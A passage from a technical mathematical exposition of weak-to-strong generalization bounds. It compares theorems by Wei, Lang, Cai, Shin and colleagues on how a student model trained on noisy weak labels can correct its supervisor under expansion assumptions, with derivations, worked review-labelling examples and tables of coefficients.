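As C goes from 3 to infinity, λ goes only from 1.5 to 2. We can also simply set λ = 2, which is at least as large as the required value for every C. The minimiser then has e + 2ρ of at most α + 2μ, the value for the true labelling. Lemma 4.2 holds for any student, so we can apply it to this one with whatever C the data have, and the result is

m ≤ 2α/(C − 1) + 2(C + 1)μ/(C − 1).

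Without overlap, this is the published bound, and we can train the student without knowing C. With overlap, we calculate that not knowing C adds 2μ/(C − 1) to the bound, which is μ/2 when C = 5. We still need C to compute the bound.

Setting the weight λ too low is riskier than setting it too high. In the arrangement of 100 reviews with C = 2.5, the published formula gives λ = 1.43. The copy then scores 1.43 × 12% = 17%, which is lower than the true labelling's 20%, so the copy is chosen. With λ = 2, the copy scores 24% and the true labelling is chosen.

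Wei and colleagues did not derive the weight from C in their experiments either. Counts of disagreements and inconsistencies are hard to minimise directly, so they used two standard substitutes, cross-entropy loss on the weak labels and a penalty on predictions that change under small adversarial changes to the image. They tried weights of 3, 10 and 30 on the penalty and kept the one with the best validation accuracy. These weights are not comparable to λ because the two losses have different scales.

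The experiments covered six pairs of image datasets. In each, the supervisor learned from one dataset and labelled the other. For example, a supervisor trained on handwritten digits was 57.3% accurate on the same kind of digits over coloured backgrounds. A student that only fitted the supervisor's labels reached 60.7%, and adding the consistency penalty raised this to 79.8%. The penalty helped on all six pairs, though by only 0.3 points on one. On three pairs, including the one in the example, the supervisor's error was above one third, so the theorem did not apply, yet the students still improved. The theorem's conditions are therefore sufficient for improvement but not necessary.

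### Why the bound grows with α at all

The two-view setting is a good test of how tight Lemma 4.2 is, because we know the student's error exactly. If the views are independent, any set of wrongly labelled pages grows by a factor of at least 1/α, the largest C the theorem allows. With α = 20%, a perfect student has e = 20% and ρ = 0. The lemma bounds its error at 1.5 × 20% − 20% = 10%, although its true error is zero.

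The loss occurs in the count that gave us q, which subtracts all the wrongly labelled examples from the neighbourhood of the shared mistakes in case they all lie inside it. But if the student is consistent at a wrongly labelled example in this neighbourhood, it must also be wrong there, so the example is already one of the shared mistakes. Any neighbour outside the set of shared mistakes is therefore either a new mistake or an example at which the student is inconsistent.

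If t is the share of new mistakes, this gives (C − 1)v ≤ t + ρ. The student's disagreements include its new mistakes and its corrections, so t is at most e − α + s, and s is at most v + ρ. Putting these together, we get (C − 2)v ≤ e − α + 2ρ. The accounting rule then gives, for any C above 2,

m ≤ C(e − α + 2ρ)/(C − 2).

This bound does not appear in Wei and colleagues' paper. We derived it using no assumptions beyond theirs. With C = 1/α and ρ = 0, it becomes (e − α)/(1 − 2α), the formula for two independent views.

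For a student that minimises e + 2ρ, we again compare with the true labelling, whose value is at most α + 2μ. The α cancels, which leaves

m ≤ 2Cμ/(C − 2).

With C = 5, the student's error is at most 3.3 times the class overlap, and zero if there is no overlap. The supervisor's error now matters only because C must be above 2 and at most 1/ā, so ā must be below one half. Roughly, this ensures that wrong labels are a minority in any group of examples that a consistent student must label the same way.

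Wei and colleagues compare Theorem 4.3 with their Theorem 3.6, a result for learning without labels whose bound depends on μ but not on α. They attribute the extra α term in Theorem 4.3 to its weaker assumptions about expansion and consistency. But the term seems to come from the proof, since the tighter count removes it under the same expansion assumption.

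## Bounds that use the supervisor's error only as an entry condition

Some theorems bound the student's error in terms of the class overlap μ, and the supervisor's error α determines only whether they apply. The simplest is Wei and colleagues' Theorem 3.6, which involves no supervisor.

### Finding the classes without labels

The student in Theorem 3.6 sorts unlabelled examples into as many groups as there are classes. Unlabelled data cannot determine which group corresponds to which class, so the theorem counts mistakes under the one-to-one matching of groups to classes that gives the fewest.

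The student minimises its inconsistent share ρ, but it has to use each label on more than max(2/(C − 1), 2) · ρ of the examples. Without this constraint it could call every review positive, which is perfectly consistent and useless. The theorem also assumes that every set of up to half a class expands by a factor C above 1, and that the smallest class makes up more than max(2/(C − 1), 2) · μ of the data. Up to renaming, the student's error is then at most

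max(C/(C − 1), 2) · μ.

For the Gaussian clouds at their basic radius, C = 1.5 and the bound is 3μ. If the overlap μ is 1%, the student's error is at most 3%, provided every class makes up more than 4% of the data.

The proof first uses the constraint on label frequencies to show that each label covers more than half of the consistent examples in exactly one true class, which fixes the renaming. The examples where the student is consistent but still wrong make up at most half of any class, so they must expand. A consistent neighbour in the same class would have the same wrong label and would already be in the set, so every new neighbour is inconsistent. For C up to 2, the new neighbours have at least C − 1 times the mass of the set, so the set has mass at most ρ/(C − 1). Adding the inconsistent examples bounds the student's error by Cρ/(C − 1), and ρ is at most μ because the true labelling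 also satisfies the constraint. For larger C the factor stays at 2, because a set that fills half a class can at most double.

We then need a supervisor only to name the groups. With two classes, we can choose the naming that disagrees less with the weak labels. If the grouping has error ε under the right naming and the supervisor has error α, the two disagree on at most α + ε of the examples, so we choose the right naming whenever α + ε is below one half. By our calculation, a supervisor with 46% error is good enough in the Gaussian example, and the student's error is still at most 3%.

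The main weakness is the assumption that each class is connected. Suppose positive and negative reviews are equally common, but the positive ones fall into two equal halves with no links between them. A student can then label one of these halves positive and everything else negative. Its labels are perfectly consistent between neighbours and it uses both labels often, but it is wrong on 25% of the data.

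### Bounds for classes made of several parts

*A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2021) requires expansion only within components, which are parts of a class. It also separates the source, where the supervisor provides labels, from the target, where we want the student to be accurate. For the word rule, the source could be the reviews it labels and the target all the others. The supervisor may even be wrong on the whole target.

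Each component contains source and target examples of a single class. The theorems use four quantities:

- The margin γ is above 0. On the source examples of every component, the supervisor gives the correct label more often than any single wrong label, by at least γ.
- The weight ratio w (r in the paper) limits the shift. No component's share of the target is more than w times its share of the source.
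- The true labelling has an inconsistent share below μ on an equal mixture of source and target.
- Every set of up to half a component expands by a factor C above 1, measured on an equal mixture of the component's source and target examples.

The student minimises its disagreement with the supervisor on the source, subject to the hard constraint that ρ is at most μ. Theorem 2.1 bounds its error on the target by

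max((C + 1)/(C − 1), 3) · 8wμ/γ.

Theorem 2.2 replaces the factor C with constant expansion. Take any set whose share of the data is at least q and which fills at most half of each component. Its neighbourhood must exceed it by at least μ, or by the set's own size if that is smaller. Sets below q need not expand at all. The bound becomes

(2 max(q, μ) + μ) · 8w/γ.

The published statement of Theorem 2.2 has an extra factor of μ, which appears to be a misprint. The factor does not follow from the lemmas in the proof, and it is absent from the finite-sample version. Without it, setting q = μ/(C − 1) gives Theorem 2.1 exactly, as it should, because expansion by a factor C implies constant expansion with that cutoff.

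Cai and colleagues also prove a general version in which a third, unlabelled distribution links source and target. If all three distributions are the same, as in the rest of our discussion, 8w/γ becomes 4/γ.

### What it costs to remove α

The bound still depends on the supervisor's error through γ. With two labels and an error rate of at most ā in every component, γ is 1 − 2ā, so the bound grows as the supervisor's accuracy falls towards chance. If C is at least 2, the bound is 20μ for ā = 20% and 120μ for ā = 45%.

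The factor 1/γ comes from the possibility that the student mislabels a whole component. This adds at least γ times the component's size to its disagreement with the supervisor. The student can save disagreement elsewhere by copying some of the supervisor's mistakes, but only on examples where it departs from its own majority label in a component. Let B be the share of all such examples. The true labelling satisfies the constraint on ρ and has e = α, so the student's e is at most α. The components that it mislabels can therefore make up at most B/γ of the data. Adding its minority labels elsewhere gives

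m ≤ (1 + 1/γ) · B.

This count is ours; the published proof gives 4B/γ, at least twice as large, because it sorts components with an intermediate threshold of γ/2. The bound on B also improves when there are only two labels. Cai and colleagues split the minority labels into two groups, each filling at most half a component, and bound each group separately. With two labels there is only one minority label, so no split is needed and B is at most max(C/(C − 1), 2) · μ, as in Theorem 3.6.

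The following table applies these bounds to two Gaussian classes at the basic radius, with the same supervisor error in both. For sets of up to half a class, C is 1.68, which Wei and colleagues round down to 1.5. The last column uses our count of shared mistakes from the previous section, which also applies to this student because e ≤ α and ρ ≤ μ together give m ≤ 2Cμ/(C − 2). In this last bound, C refers only to sets no larger than the supervisor's error.

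| Supervisor's error | Cai and colleagues' bound | Our count for two labels | Count of shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19.6μ | 5.5μ | 4.1μ |
| 20% | 26.2μ | 6.6μ | 6.9μ |
| 30% | 39.3μ | 8.6μ | 16.5μ |
| 40% | 78.6μ | 14.8μ | no bound (C below 2) |

Expansion over larger sets is therefore most useful when the supervisor is poor. It is also, in one respect, a stronger assumption than that of Theorem 4.3 (the bound proportional to α), which requires only sets up to size ā to expand.

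The margin condition can be harder to meet than a limit on α. Suppose the positive reviews that praise a villain form their own component, and the word rule gets nearly all of them wrong. Even if the rule's error is only 20% over the whole class, γ would be negative in that component and the theorems would not apply. Dividing a class into smaller components makes the margin condition harder to satisfy, although it makes expansion easier.

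The hard constraint is also a drawback, because training the student requires choosing a value for μ. If that value is below the share of points on which the true labelling is inconsistent, the true labelling violates the constraint and the proof fails. Lang and colleagues object that the student has to be very robust to adversarial changes.

Cai and colleagues tested the idea on ENTITY-30, a set of ImageNet pictures in 30 broad categories such as insects. Each category's subcategories were divided at random between source and target. A model trained only on the source was 56.7% accurate on the target, and FixMatch, which adds a consistency penalty, raised this to 72.6%. About four points of the gain came from an extra step that pushes the predicted class frequencies towards those of the labelled data. Accuracy on the source fell from 91.9% to 90.9%. Because the source labels were correct,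 the experiment shows labels spreading to new subcategories but gives little evidence about whether a student can correct a supervisor's mistakes.

### All or nothing

If the student is fully consistent and the classes do not overlap, we can show that its error is zero under the expansion condition of Theorem 4.3. As before, only sets of up to a share ā of a class have to expand, and C is at most 1/ā. We also assume a continuous distribution, so that every set contains subsets of any smaller size. We derived the zero-error result ourselves by considering the student's mistakes in one class.

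1. Every neighbour of a mistake within the class gets the same wrong label, so it is also a mistake. The set of mistakes has no neighbours outside itself.
2. A non-empty set of size ā or less would have to expand. The student therefore makes no mistakes in the class or gets more than ā of it wrong.
3. In the second case, take a subset of the mistakes of size exactly ā. Its neighbourhood makes up at least Cā of the class and consists entirely of mistakes, so the student gets at least Cā of the class wrong.
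4. The supervisor is wrong on at most ā of the class, so the student disagrees with it on at least (C − 1)ā. This exceeds the supervisor's error in the class by at least (C − 2)ā.

In a class where the student makes no mistakes, its disagreement with the supervisor equals the supervisor's error. If C is above 2, mistakes in even one class therefore push e above α, so a student with e ≤ α must have zero error.

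For example, suppose the rule mislabels 20 of 100 positive reviews and C = 4. A consistent student gets either none of the 100 wrong or at least 80. In the second case it disagrees with the rule on at least 60 reviews, compared with 20 for a perfect student. Because of this gap, training does not have to be exact. If positive and negative reviews are equally common, the student's disagreement rate with the rule can exceed α by anything less than 20 percentage points and the student will still have no errors.

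With the same numbers, Theorem 4.3 bounds the student's error at 2α/(C − 1) = 13.3%. No fully consistent student covered by the theorem reaches this bound, but simple examples reach Lang and colleagues' relative-expansion bound.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Our count of shared mistakes gives m ≤ C(e − α + 2ρ)/(C − 2), which limits the error of a student with e ≤ α to 2Cρ/(C − 2). This limit is proportional to the student's inconsistency ρ and does not depend on α, so the α term in Theorem 4.3 is not needed to cover students that are sometimes inconsistent.

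For very inconsistent students, the training objective J from Lemma 4.2 can be lower than this count. This happens only when e + Cρ > (C − 1)α, which is exactly when J exceeds the trivial bound e + α. The smaller of our count and the trivial bound is therefore never larger than J.

We can also remove α for the student that Theorem 4.3 itself describes, which minimises e + λρ with λ = 2C/(C + 1). Comparing it with the true labelling gives e + λρ ≤ α + λμ. Its error is at least α − e, so ρ is at most μ + m/λ. Together these limit e − α + 2ρ to 2μ + m/C, and substituting this into the count gives, for C above 3,

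m ≤ 2Cμ/(C − 3).

With C = 5, this bound is 5μ, compared with the published 0.5α + 2.5μ. If there is no overlap, the student has no errors. Cai and colleagues say α is absent from their bound because they enforce consistency strictly instead of balancing it against the fit to the weak labels. Under this stronger expansion, balancing the two also gives a bound without α.

Continuity matters only for the third step. Suppose one widely copied text makes up 30% of the positive reviews and has no neighbours, while the other 70% are rare texts that are all neighbours of one another. If the rule's error is 20%, then C = 3.5, and the third step would rule out any mistake set smaller than 70%. Yet a consistent student can get just the copied text wrong. This student disagrees with the rule on 50% of the class, so it does not satisfy e ≤ α. To prove zero error without continuity, we can start from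 the mistakes that student and supervisor share. These make up at most ā of each class, so they must expand, and the count above gives m = 0 when ρ = 0.

If classes overlap, so that a positive and a negative review share a permitted transformation, no student can be both correct and consistent on both reviews. A fully consistent student with e ≤ α would have to make no errors, so with such overlap, any student with e ≤ α must be somewhat inconsistent.

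The argument needs C above 2. Suppose 20 mislabelled positive reviews and 20 correctly labelled ones form one group, the other 60 form another, and reviews are neighbours exactly when they are in the same group. The set that grows least when its neighbours are added doubles in size, so C = 2. A consistent student can get the whole group of 40 wrong and disagree with the rule on only 20 reviews. A perfect student also disagrees on 20, so the two fit the weak labels equally well, but the first has an error of 40%, twice the rule's. If the group contained only 10 correctly labelled reviews alongside the 20 mislabelled ones, C would be 1.5, and the student that gets the group wrong would fit the weak labels better than the perfect student.

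## The relative-expansion bound and the case that attains it

Within-class expansion gives no bound when some wrongly labelled reviews have no neighbours, because a set of such reviews cannot grow. The correction theorem of Lang and colleagues can still give a bound. It applies for any relative expansion factor c above 0, where c measures how many of the wrongly labelled examples the correctly labelled ones reach.

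### Two forms of the theorem

The stronger form is Theorem B.1, in the appendix of the paper. For one class, it states that

m ≤ [e − α(2c′ − 1) + 2c′αρ]/(1 − 2c′α), with c′ = c/(1 − α + cα).

The theorem covers any student that disagrees with the supervisor or is inconsistent on at most a fraction 1 − q − α of the class, however the student was trained. If α = 20% and the size cutoff q is 10%, this limit is 70%, which almost any trained student meets.

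The limit guarantees that the set which has to expand is above the cutoff. This set contains the correctly labelled examples on which the student is both right and consistent. The exceptions make up at most (1 − q − α)/(1 − α) of the correctly labelled examples, which leaves at least q/(1 − α), and this is more than q. (The paper's proof multiplies by 1 − α here where it should divide, but its conclusion is correct. If q = 0 the set may be empty, and then there is nothing to prove.)

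With a higher cutoff q, fewer sets have to expand, so c can rise but not fall, while the limit on disagreement falls. In the earlier arrangement of 1,000 reviews, 400 of the 800 correctly labelled ones had no wrongly labelled neighbours. With q below one half, c is 0. With q at one half, every set that has to expand includes at least one of the other 400 correctly labelled reviews. Each of those is a neighbour of all 200 wrongly labelled reviews, so c rises to 1, but the theorem then covers only students that disagree with the rule on at most 30% of the reviews.

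The main text of the paper gives a simpler form, Theorem 4.1:

m ≤ e + α(1 − 3c/2) + 2αρ/(1 − 2α).

This bound has the same form as the trivial bound e + α, but with a smaller multiple of α. Its conditions are stricter. The cutoff q must be below ¾(1 − 2α), and the student may disagree or be inconsistent on at most (1 − α + 3cα)/4 of the class. For α = 20% and c = 0.8, these limits are 45% and 32%.

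The constants in both forms did not change between the first version of the paper, from May 2024, and the version published at NeurIPS later that year.

### Deriving the tight form

For a consistent student and two labels, Theorem B.1 follows from the inequality r ≥ cv and the accounting rule in a few lines. Here v is the share of the correctly labelled examples that the student gets right. The student's new mistakes make up e − αr of the class, and the correctly labelled examples make up 1 − α, so

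v = 1 − (e − αr)/(1 − α).

We put this into r ≥ cv and solve for r:

r ≥ c(1 − α − e)/(1 − α − cα).

The accounting rule m = e + α − 2αr then gives

m ≤ e + α − 2cα(1 − α − e)/(1 − α − cα).

This is a rearrangement of Theorem B.1 with ρ = 0. For the student with α = 20%, e = 18% and c = 0.8, it gives r ≥ 77.5% and m ≤ 7%, the same result we reached earlier by repeating the neighbour argument. With two labels, every step after r ≥ cv is an exact substitution, so the bound is exact when expansion gives only its minimum number of corrections. With more labels, the substitutions become inequalities, but the bound still holds.

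The constant c′ has a simple interpretation. The inequality r ≥ cv compares the student's accuracy on the supervisor's mistakes with its accuracy on the correctly labelled examples. If we compare it with accuracy on the whole class instead, we get

r ≥ c′(1 − m).

For two independent views, we had r = 1 − m exactly. Relative expansion therefore guarantees at least a fraction c′ of the corrections that an equally accurate student would make under independence. With α = 20% and c = 0.75, that fraction is 0.79. When c = 1, c′ = 1 and the bound becomes Blum and Mitchell's, (e − α)/(1 − 2α).

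### What the headline form gives up

Lang and colleagues get from one form to the other through a corollary with a free parameter, Δ. For a consistent student, it gives

m ≤ e + α(1 − 2cΔ)

for any Δ that satisfies e ≤ cαΔ + (1 − α)(1 − Δ). They then set Δ = 3/4, which turns 2cΔ into 3c/2. They chose this value because it was small enough for the condition on e to hold in their experiments.

The paper does not interpret Δ, but the derivation above suggests what it is. The condition on e holds exactly when

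Δ ≤ (1 − α − e)/(1 − α − cα),

and the right-hand side is the smallest value that v can take. Δ is therefore a guaranteed accuracy on the correctly labelled examples, and the corollary puts r ≥ cΔ into the accounting rule. The largest permitted Δ gives back the tight form. Setting Δ to 3/4 amounts to assuming that the student may be wrong on a quarter of the examples that the supervisor labelled correctly.

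In the example with e = 18%, the student must be right on at least 96.9% of those examples. Replacing 96.9% with 75% raises the bound from 7% to 14%.

The two forms agree only when e is at Theorem 4.1's upper limit, and the gap between them widens as the student fits the weak labels better. For a consistent student, e is at least cα. When e = cα, the headline form is higher by cα/2 and equals α(1 − c/2), which is never below α/2. Theorem 4.1 therefore cannot guarantee that a student removes more than half of the supervisor's errors, even when c = 1 and the student is perfect. This also holds for inconsistent students, because the ρ term raises the bound by more than inconsistency can lower e.

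The stricter condition on q also rules out the arrangement of 1,000 reviews above, which needs a cutoff of one half, because Theorem 4.1 allows only 45% at that error rate. One remedy, mentioned in the paper, is to drop the limit on q and require the student to meet the disagreement limits of both theorems. Lang and colleagues use the tight form for the bounds they compute on film reviews.

### A case that attains the bound

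The tight form cannot be improved without further information, as an example with 100 positive reviews shows. The rule mislabels 20 of them. The 80 correctly labelled reviews are all neighbours of one another and of 15 of the mislabelled ones. The other 5 have no neighbours.

Any set of correctly labelled reviews, however small, reaches 15 of the 20 mislabelled ones (75%). The ratio that defines c is smallest for the full set of 80 correctly labelled reviews, where it is 75%/100%, so c = 0.75 with no cutoff.

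Now consider a student that labels the 95 linked reviews positive and copies the rule on the 5 isolated ones. It is consistent everywhere. It disagrees with the rule on the 15 reviews that it corrects, so e = 15%, and it is wrong only on the 5 isolated reviews, so m = 5%. The theorem gives

r ≥ 0.75 × (0.8 − 0.15)/(0.8 − 0.15) = 0.75,

m ≤ 15% + 20% − 2 × 20% × 0.75 = 5%,

which is the student's actual error.

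Training would also choose this student, because no other consistent student fits the weak labels as well. A consistent student has to give all 95 linked reviews the same label. It disagrees with the rule on 80 of them if it calls them negative, and on 15 if it calls them positive. Copying the rule on the isolated reviews adds no disagreement.

The paper defines expansion with a strict inequality, so the neighbours must make up more than c times the share of the original set. In our example the full set reaches exactly 75%, so c can be any number below 0.75, and the bound comes as close to 5% as we like. The proof needs only "at least" rather than "more than". With that weaker condition, c can equal 0.75 and the example attains the bound.

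The same construction works for any α below one half and any c. If we link a share c of the mislabelled examples to all the correct ones and isolate the rest, the best-fitting consistent student has e = cα and m = α(1 − c).

Larger values of e require a second linked group on which the student is wrong. The following arrangement of 1,000 reviews has α = 20% and c = 0.8. All reviews within a linked group are neighbours, and no links run between groups.

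| Group | Rule right | Rule wrong | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| First linked group | 775 | 155 | Right on all |
| Second linked group | 25 | 5 | Wrong on all |
| Isolated reviews | 0 | 40 | Wrong on all |

The student disagrees with the rule on the 155 reviews it corrects and the 25 where it makes a new mistake, so e = 18%. The student is wrong on 25 + 5 + 40 = 70 reviews, so its error is 7%, which again equals the bound.

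By changing the sizes of the groups, we can do this for every e between cα and 1 − α, the whole range that the theorem covers when q = 0. For a consistent student and two labels, no valid bound that depends only on α, c and e can be lower than Theorem B.1. (These arrangements are ours. The paper does not discuss whether its bound is tight.)

In the second arrangement, though, training would not produce this student, because labelling the second group correctly would reduce its disagreement with the weak labels there from 25 reviews to 5. A theorem restricted to students that fit the weak labels as well as possible might therefore give a tighter bound when e is well above cα.

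The value α(1 − c) is also the lowest that the bound can reach for a given c, which matters when choosing a student model. Lang and colleagues point out that a richer class of students may fit the weak labels better, which lowers e, but may also contain students whose sets expand less, which lowers c. Suppose that α = 20% and a simple class has c = 0.8 and e = 18%, for a bound of 7%. If a richer class has c = 0.6, its bound is at least 20% × 0.4 = 8%, so no reduction in e can bring it down to 7%.

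### The certificate for a perfect student

For a perfect student, e = α. With ρ = 0, the tight form then bounds its error by

2α(1 − α)(1 − c)/(1 − α − cα).

This is zero only if c = 1. On the 100 reviews above, a perfect student also corrects the 5 isolated reviews, so e rises from 15% to 20% and the error falls from 5% to zero. But its bound is 12.3%, compared with 5% for the student that copied the rule on those reviews, so choosing the student with the lower bound would mean choosing the worse one.

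This is unavoidable in the theorem, because α, c and e do not show whether additional disagreements are corrections or new mistakes. For example, suppose a set of 1,300 reviews has the same α of 20% and c of 0.75. One linked group has 960 correctly labelled reviews and 180 mislabelled ones, and a second has 80 and 15. The other 65 mislabelled reviews are isolated. A student that is right only on the first group makes 180 corrections and 80 new mistakes, so its e is also 20%. Its error is (80 + 15 + 65)/1,300 = 12.3%. It has the same α, c and e as the perfect student on the 100 reviews, so any bound that uses only these numbers must be at least 12.3% for both students.

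The next table gives both forms of the bound at α = 20% for the two students. The "best fit" is a consistent student with e = cα, the smallest possible disagreement.

| c | Tight form, best fit | Tight form, perfect student | Headline form, best fit | Headline form, perfect student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 22.9% | 15% | 25% |
| 0.75 | 5% | 12.3% | 12.5% | 17.5% |
| 0.9 | 2% | 5.2% | 11% | 13% |
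| 1 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% |

At c = 0.5, the bound for a perfect student is higher than the 20% error of the rule itself.

Our count of shared mistakes from within-class expansion guarantees zero error for a consistent student with e = α, but it requires a within-class factor C above 2. The isolated reviews make C equal to 1, so it doesn't apply here. On data where every small set expands within its class, that count is the better choice for a perfect student.

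### Starting from the wrongly labelled examples

Lang and colleagues also restate Wei and colleagues' Theorem A.2 in terms of relative expansion, as their Theorem C.2. It starts from the wrongly labelled examples. We write b for the relative expansion factor in this direction, which the paper again calls c. It is the smallest ratio of the share of correctly labelled examples reached to the share of wrongly labelled examples at the start. The cutoff q is now a share of the wrongly labelled examples. The bound is

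m ≤ e − α + 2(qα + ρ).

The relative-expansion bound requires b > α/(1 − α). The student may disagree with the supervisor or be inconsistent on at most a fraction α + q(b(1 − α) − α) of the class.

The threshold α/(1 − α) comes from converting shares into numbers of examples. A set of wrongly labelled reviews must have more correctly labelled neighbours than members. If the rule mislabels 20 of 100 reviews, those 20 together must have more than 20 neighbours among the other 80, so the threshold is a quarter. At α = 40% the threshold is two thirds, and it approaches 1 as α approaches one half. Lang and colleagues prove that Wei and colleagues' original assumption implies the same threshold, so restating the assumption did not introduce it.

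By contrast, Theorem B.1 applies for any c above 0, although a small c gives a bound above α. Lang and colleagues regard this wider range as a practical advantage, since only Theorem B.1 applies to the positive class in their film-review data.

They also argue that Theorem C.2 is fragile when the two views are independent. Expansion then holds with no cutoff, and for q = 0 the theorem covers only students with e ≤ α, which under independence are exactly the students with zero error. No finite training sample can guarantee such a student. Theorem B.1, by contrast, covers every student with e up to 1 − α.

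However, this objection depends on keeping q at zero. If every set expands, then every set above any chosen cutoff does too, so we may pick the cutoff to suit the student. With b = 1, the smallest q that covers a student with disagreement rate e is (e − α)/(1 − 2α). Substituting it into Theorem C.2 gives

m ≤ (e − α) + 2α(e − α)/(1 − 2α) = (e − α)/(1 − 2α),

which is again Blum and Mitchell's bound. For instance, with α = 20% and e = 23%, we choose q = 5% and get m ≤ 5%.

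The earlier argument that the two directions are equivalent at c = 1 extends to smaller values, if all subsets of the correctly labelled examples expand by a factor c. For any set that makes up a share u of the wrongly labelled examples, at most (1 − u)/c of the correctly labelled ones can be without a neighbour in it. The set must therefore reach at least

1 − (1 − u)/c

of the correctly labelled examples. With c = 0.75, half of the mislabelled reviews must reach at least a third of the correct ones. Small sets may reach nothing, as the isolated reviews do, but large sets have to expand.

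If we use this guarantee in Theorem C.2 and choose the best cutoff, we get the tight form of Theorem B.1 for every consistent student with e above α. For e below α, the bound from Theorem B.1 is lower. But if we can find the expansion from wrong to correct labels directly, Theorem C.2 may do better. On the 100 reviews, every set of more than 5 mislabelled reviews reaches all 80 correct ones, so q = 25% is enough. The bound for the perfect student is then 2 × 25% × 20% = 10%, compared with 12.3%.

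The difference between the theorems matters more when we require expansion only of sets that an available student produces. The conversion above applies expansion to the correctly labelled examples without neighbours in the chosen set, and any available student might not produce that set. Expansion can then hold in one direction without the other, which is consistent with the measurements in the positive class.

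### Reviews that the rule left unlabelled

The two directions also appear together in Lang and colleagues' Theorem 4.2, which bounds the student's error on examples that the supervisor did not label and the student did not see in training. The theorem assumes that sets of unlabelled examples expand to both the correctly labelled and the wrongly labelled examples, with factor c in each case.

Suppose that a consistent student is wrong on a share u of the unlabelled reviews in a class. Those reviews reach at least cu of the correctly labelled ones, and the student is wrong there too, so it disagrees with the rule. The unlabelled reviews that it gets right reach at least c(1 − u) of the wrongly labelled ones, where being right also means disagreeing. Adding the two groups gives

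e ≥ cu(1 − α) + c(1 − u)α,

u ≤ (e − cα)/(c(1 − 2α)).

If either set is too small to expand, this count fails. The theorem therefore takes the larger of this bound and q, and requires e to be below c(1 − q − α) for a consistent student.

With α = 20%, e = 18% and c = 0.8, the student's error on unlabelled reviews is at most 4.2%, provided q is no larger. If we know only that unlabelled reviews reach correctly labelled ones, we must drop the second group, and the bound becomes e/(c(1 − α)) = 28%. Most of the guarantee therefore comes from corrections the student is forced to make. At c = 1 and q = 0, the first bound is again (e − α)/(1 − 2α).

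### Later theorems

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) reuses the correction argument with different constants. It divides examples by the patterns they contain. The supervisor can use easy patterns, such as the word "incredible", but only the student can use hard patterns, such as the overall tone of a review. Overlap examples contain both, so the supervisor labels them fairly accurately and the student can learn the hard pattern from them. The supervisor is unreliable on hard-only examples.

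Their theorem assumes expansion from correctly labelled overlap examples to wrongly labelled hard-only ones. Let α_h, e_h and m_h be the usual rates on the hard-only examples of a class, and let e_o and ρ_o be the student's disagreement rate and inconsistent share on the correctly labelled overlap examples. Then

m_h ≤ e_h + α_h − 2cα_h(1 − e_o − ρ_o).

This is the accounting rule with r ≥ c(1 − e_o − ρ_o). Neither the 3/4 nor the factor 1/(1 − 2α) appears. In Theorem B.1, the disagreement rate e mixes new mistakes on correctly labelled examples with corrections on wrongly labelled ones, and we had to solve an equation to separate them. Shin and colleagues don't need that equation because they measure new mistakes on the overlap examples alone.

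Their inequality remains useful even when the supervisor is wrong more often than right. Suppose the supervisor mislabels 60% of the hard-only reviews in a class, c = 0.8, and the student is consistent and disagrees with the supervisor on 5% of the correctly labelled overlap reviews. The student must then correct at least 76% of the supervisor's mistakes. If it disagrees with the supervisor on 46% of the hard-only reviews, its error there is at most 14.8%. However, measuring e_o requires true labels, because it refers only to correctly labelled examples.

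Shin and colleagues present the result as evidence that the student's gain depends on the overlap density, the share of examples that contain both patterns. That share does not appear in the bound. Since c compares shares within each group, doubling the number of overlap examples leaves c unchanged if the new ones have the same neighbours as the old. More overlap can lower the bound only if it gives more of the hard-only examples a correctly labelled neighbour, or if it helps the student learn the hard pattern. Their experiments support the link more directly, because when they varied the amount of overlap in the training data, the student's improvement over its supervisor rose and fell with it.

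*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) restates Theorem 4.1 with the same conditions. It uses the theorem to justify removing examples on which the supervisor has low confidence, on the grounds that this lowers α and therefore the student's error. But the theorem supports this only if the student's disagreement, e, also falls. When c is above 2/3, the multiple 1 − 3c/2 is negative, so lowering α alone raises the bound. With c = 0.8 and e = 18%, reducing α from 20% to 10% raises the headline bound from 14% to 16%, because more of the student's disagreements must now be new mistakes. If filtering also halves e, the bound falls to 7%. Filtering may also change c, since it removes some of the examples that the neighbour links connect.

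*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) uses a geometric argument to relate the student's gain to its disagreement with the supervisor. It does not use expansion or build on these constants, and it treats Lang and colleagues' result as a separate line of work.

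## The slack terms and their coefficients

The bounds are lowest when the student is consistent everywhere, the classes do not overlap, every set expands, and the population rates are known exactly. Each departure from these conditions either raises the bound or excludes some students. The table gives the coefficient of each extra term. The first two rows are theorems of Wei and colleagues, and the others are from Lang and colleagues.

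| Theorem | Inconsistent share ρ | Class overlap μ | Size cutoff q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-training, general form (A.2) | 2 | no term | 2 |
| Self-training, final form (4.3) | no term | 2C/(C − 1) | no term |
| Correction, tight form (B.1) | 2cα/(1 − α − cα) | no term | no term |
| Correction, headline form (4.1) | 2α/(1 − 2α) | no term | no term |
| Correction, from wrong labels (C.2) | 2 | no term | 2α |
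| Unlabelled examples (4.2) | 1 + α/(1 − 2α) | no term | 1, as a minimum |

### Inconsistent examples

Each inconsistent example adds two errors to the bound in Theorem A.2, because it may be a shared mistake.

Inconsistency raises the bound less directly in Theorem B.1. The theorem starts from the correctly labelled examples on which the student is right and consistent, so an inconsistent example drops out of that set. Take 100 positive reviews of which the rule mislabels 20, with c = 0.8. Losing one of the 80 correctly labelled reviews shrinks the set by 1.25%, so the number of corrections that expansion guarantees falls by 0.8 × 1.25% × 20 = 0.2. With e fixed, each lost correction becomes a new mistake, which removes another review from the set. The losses add up to 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + … = 0.25 corrections. Each lost correction adds two errors, so one inconsistent review adds half an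 error to the bound.

The headline form replaces c with 1 in this coefficient, which makes it larger.

| Supervisor's error α | Theorem A.2 | Headline form | Tight form, c = 0.8 | Tight form, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 20% | 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 2 | 1.5 | 1.04 | 0.55 |
| 40% | 2 | 4 | 2.29 | 1.00 |
| 45% | 2 | 9 | 3.79 | 1.38 |

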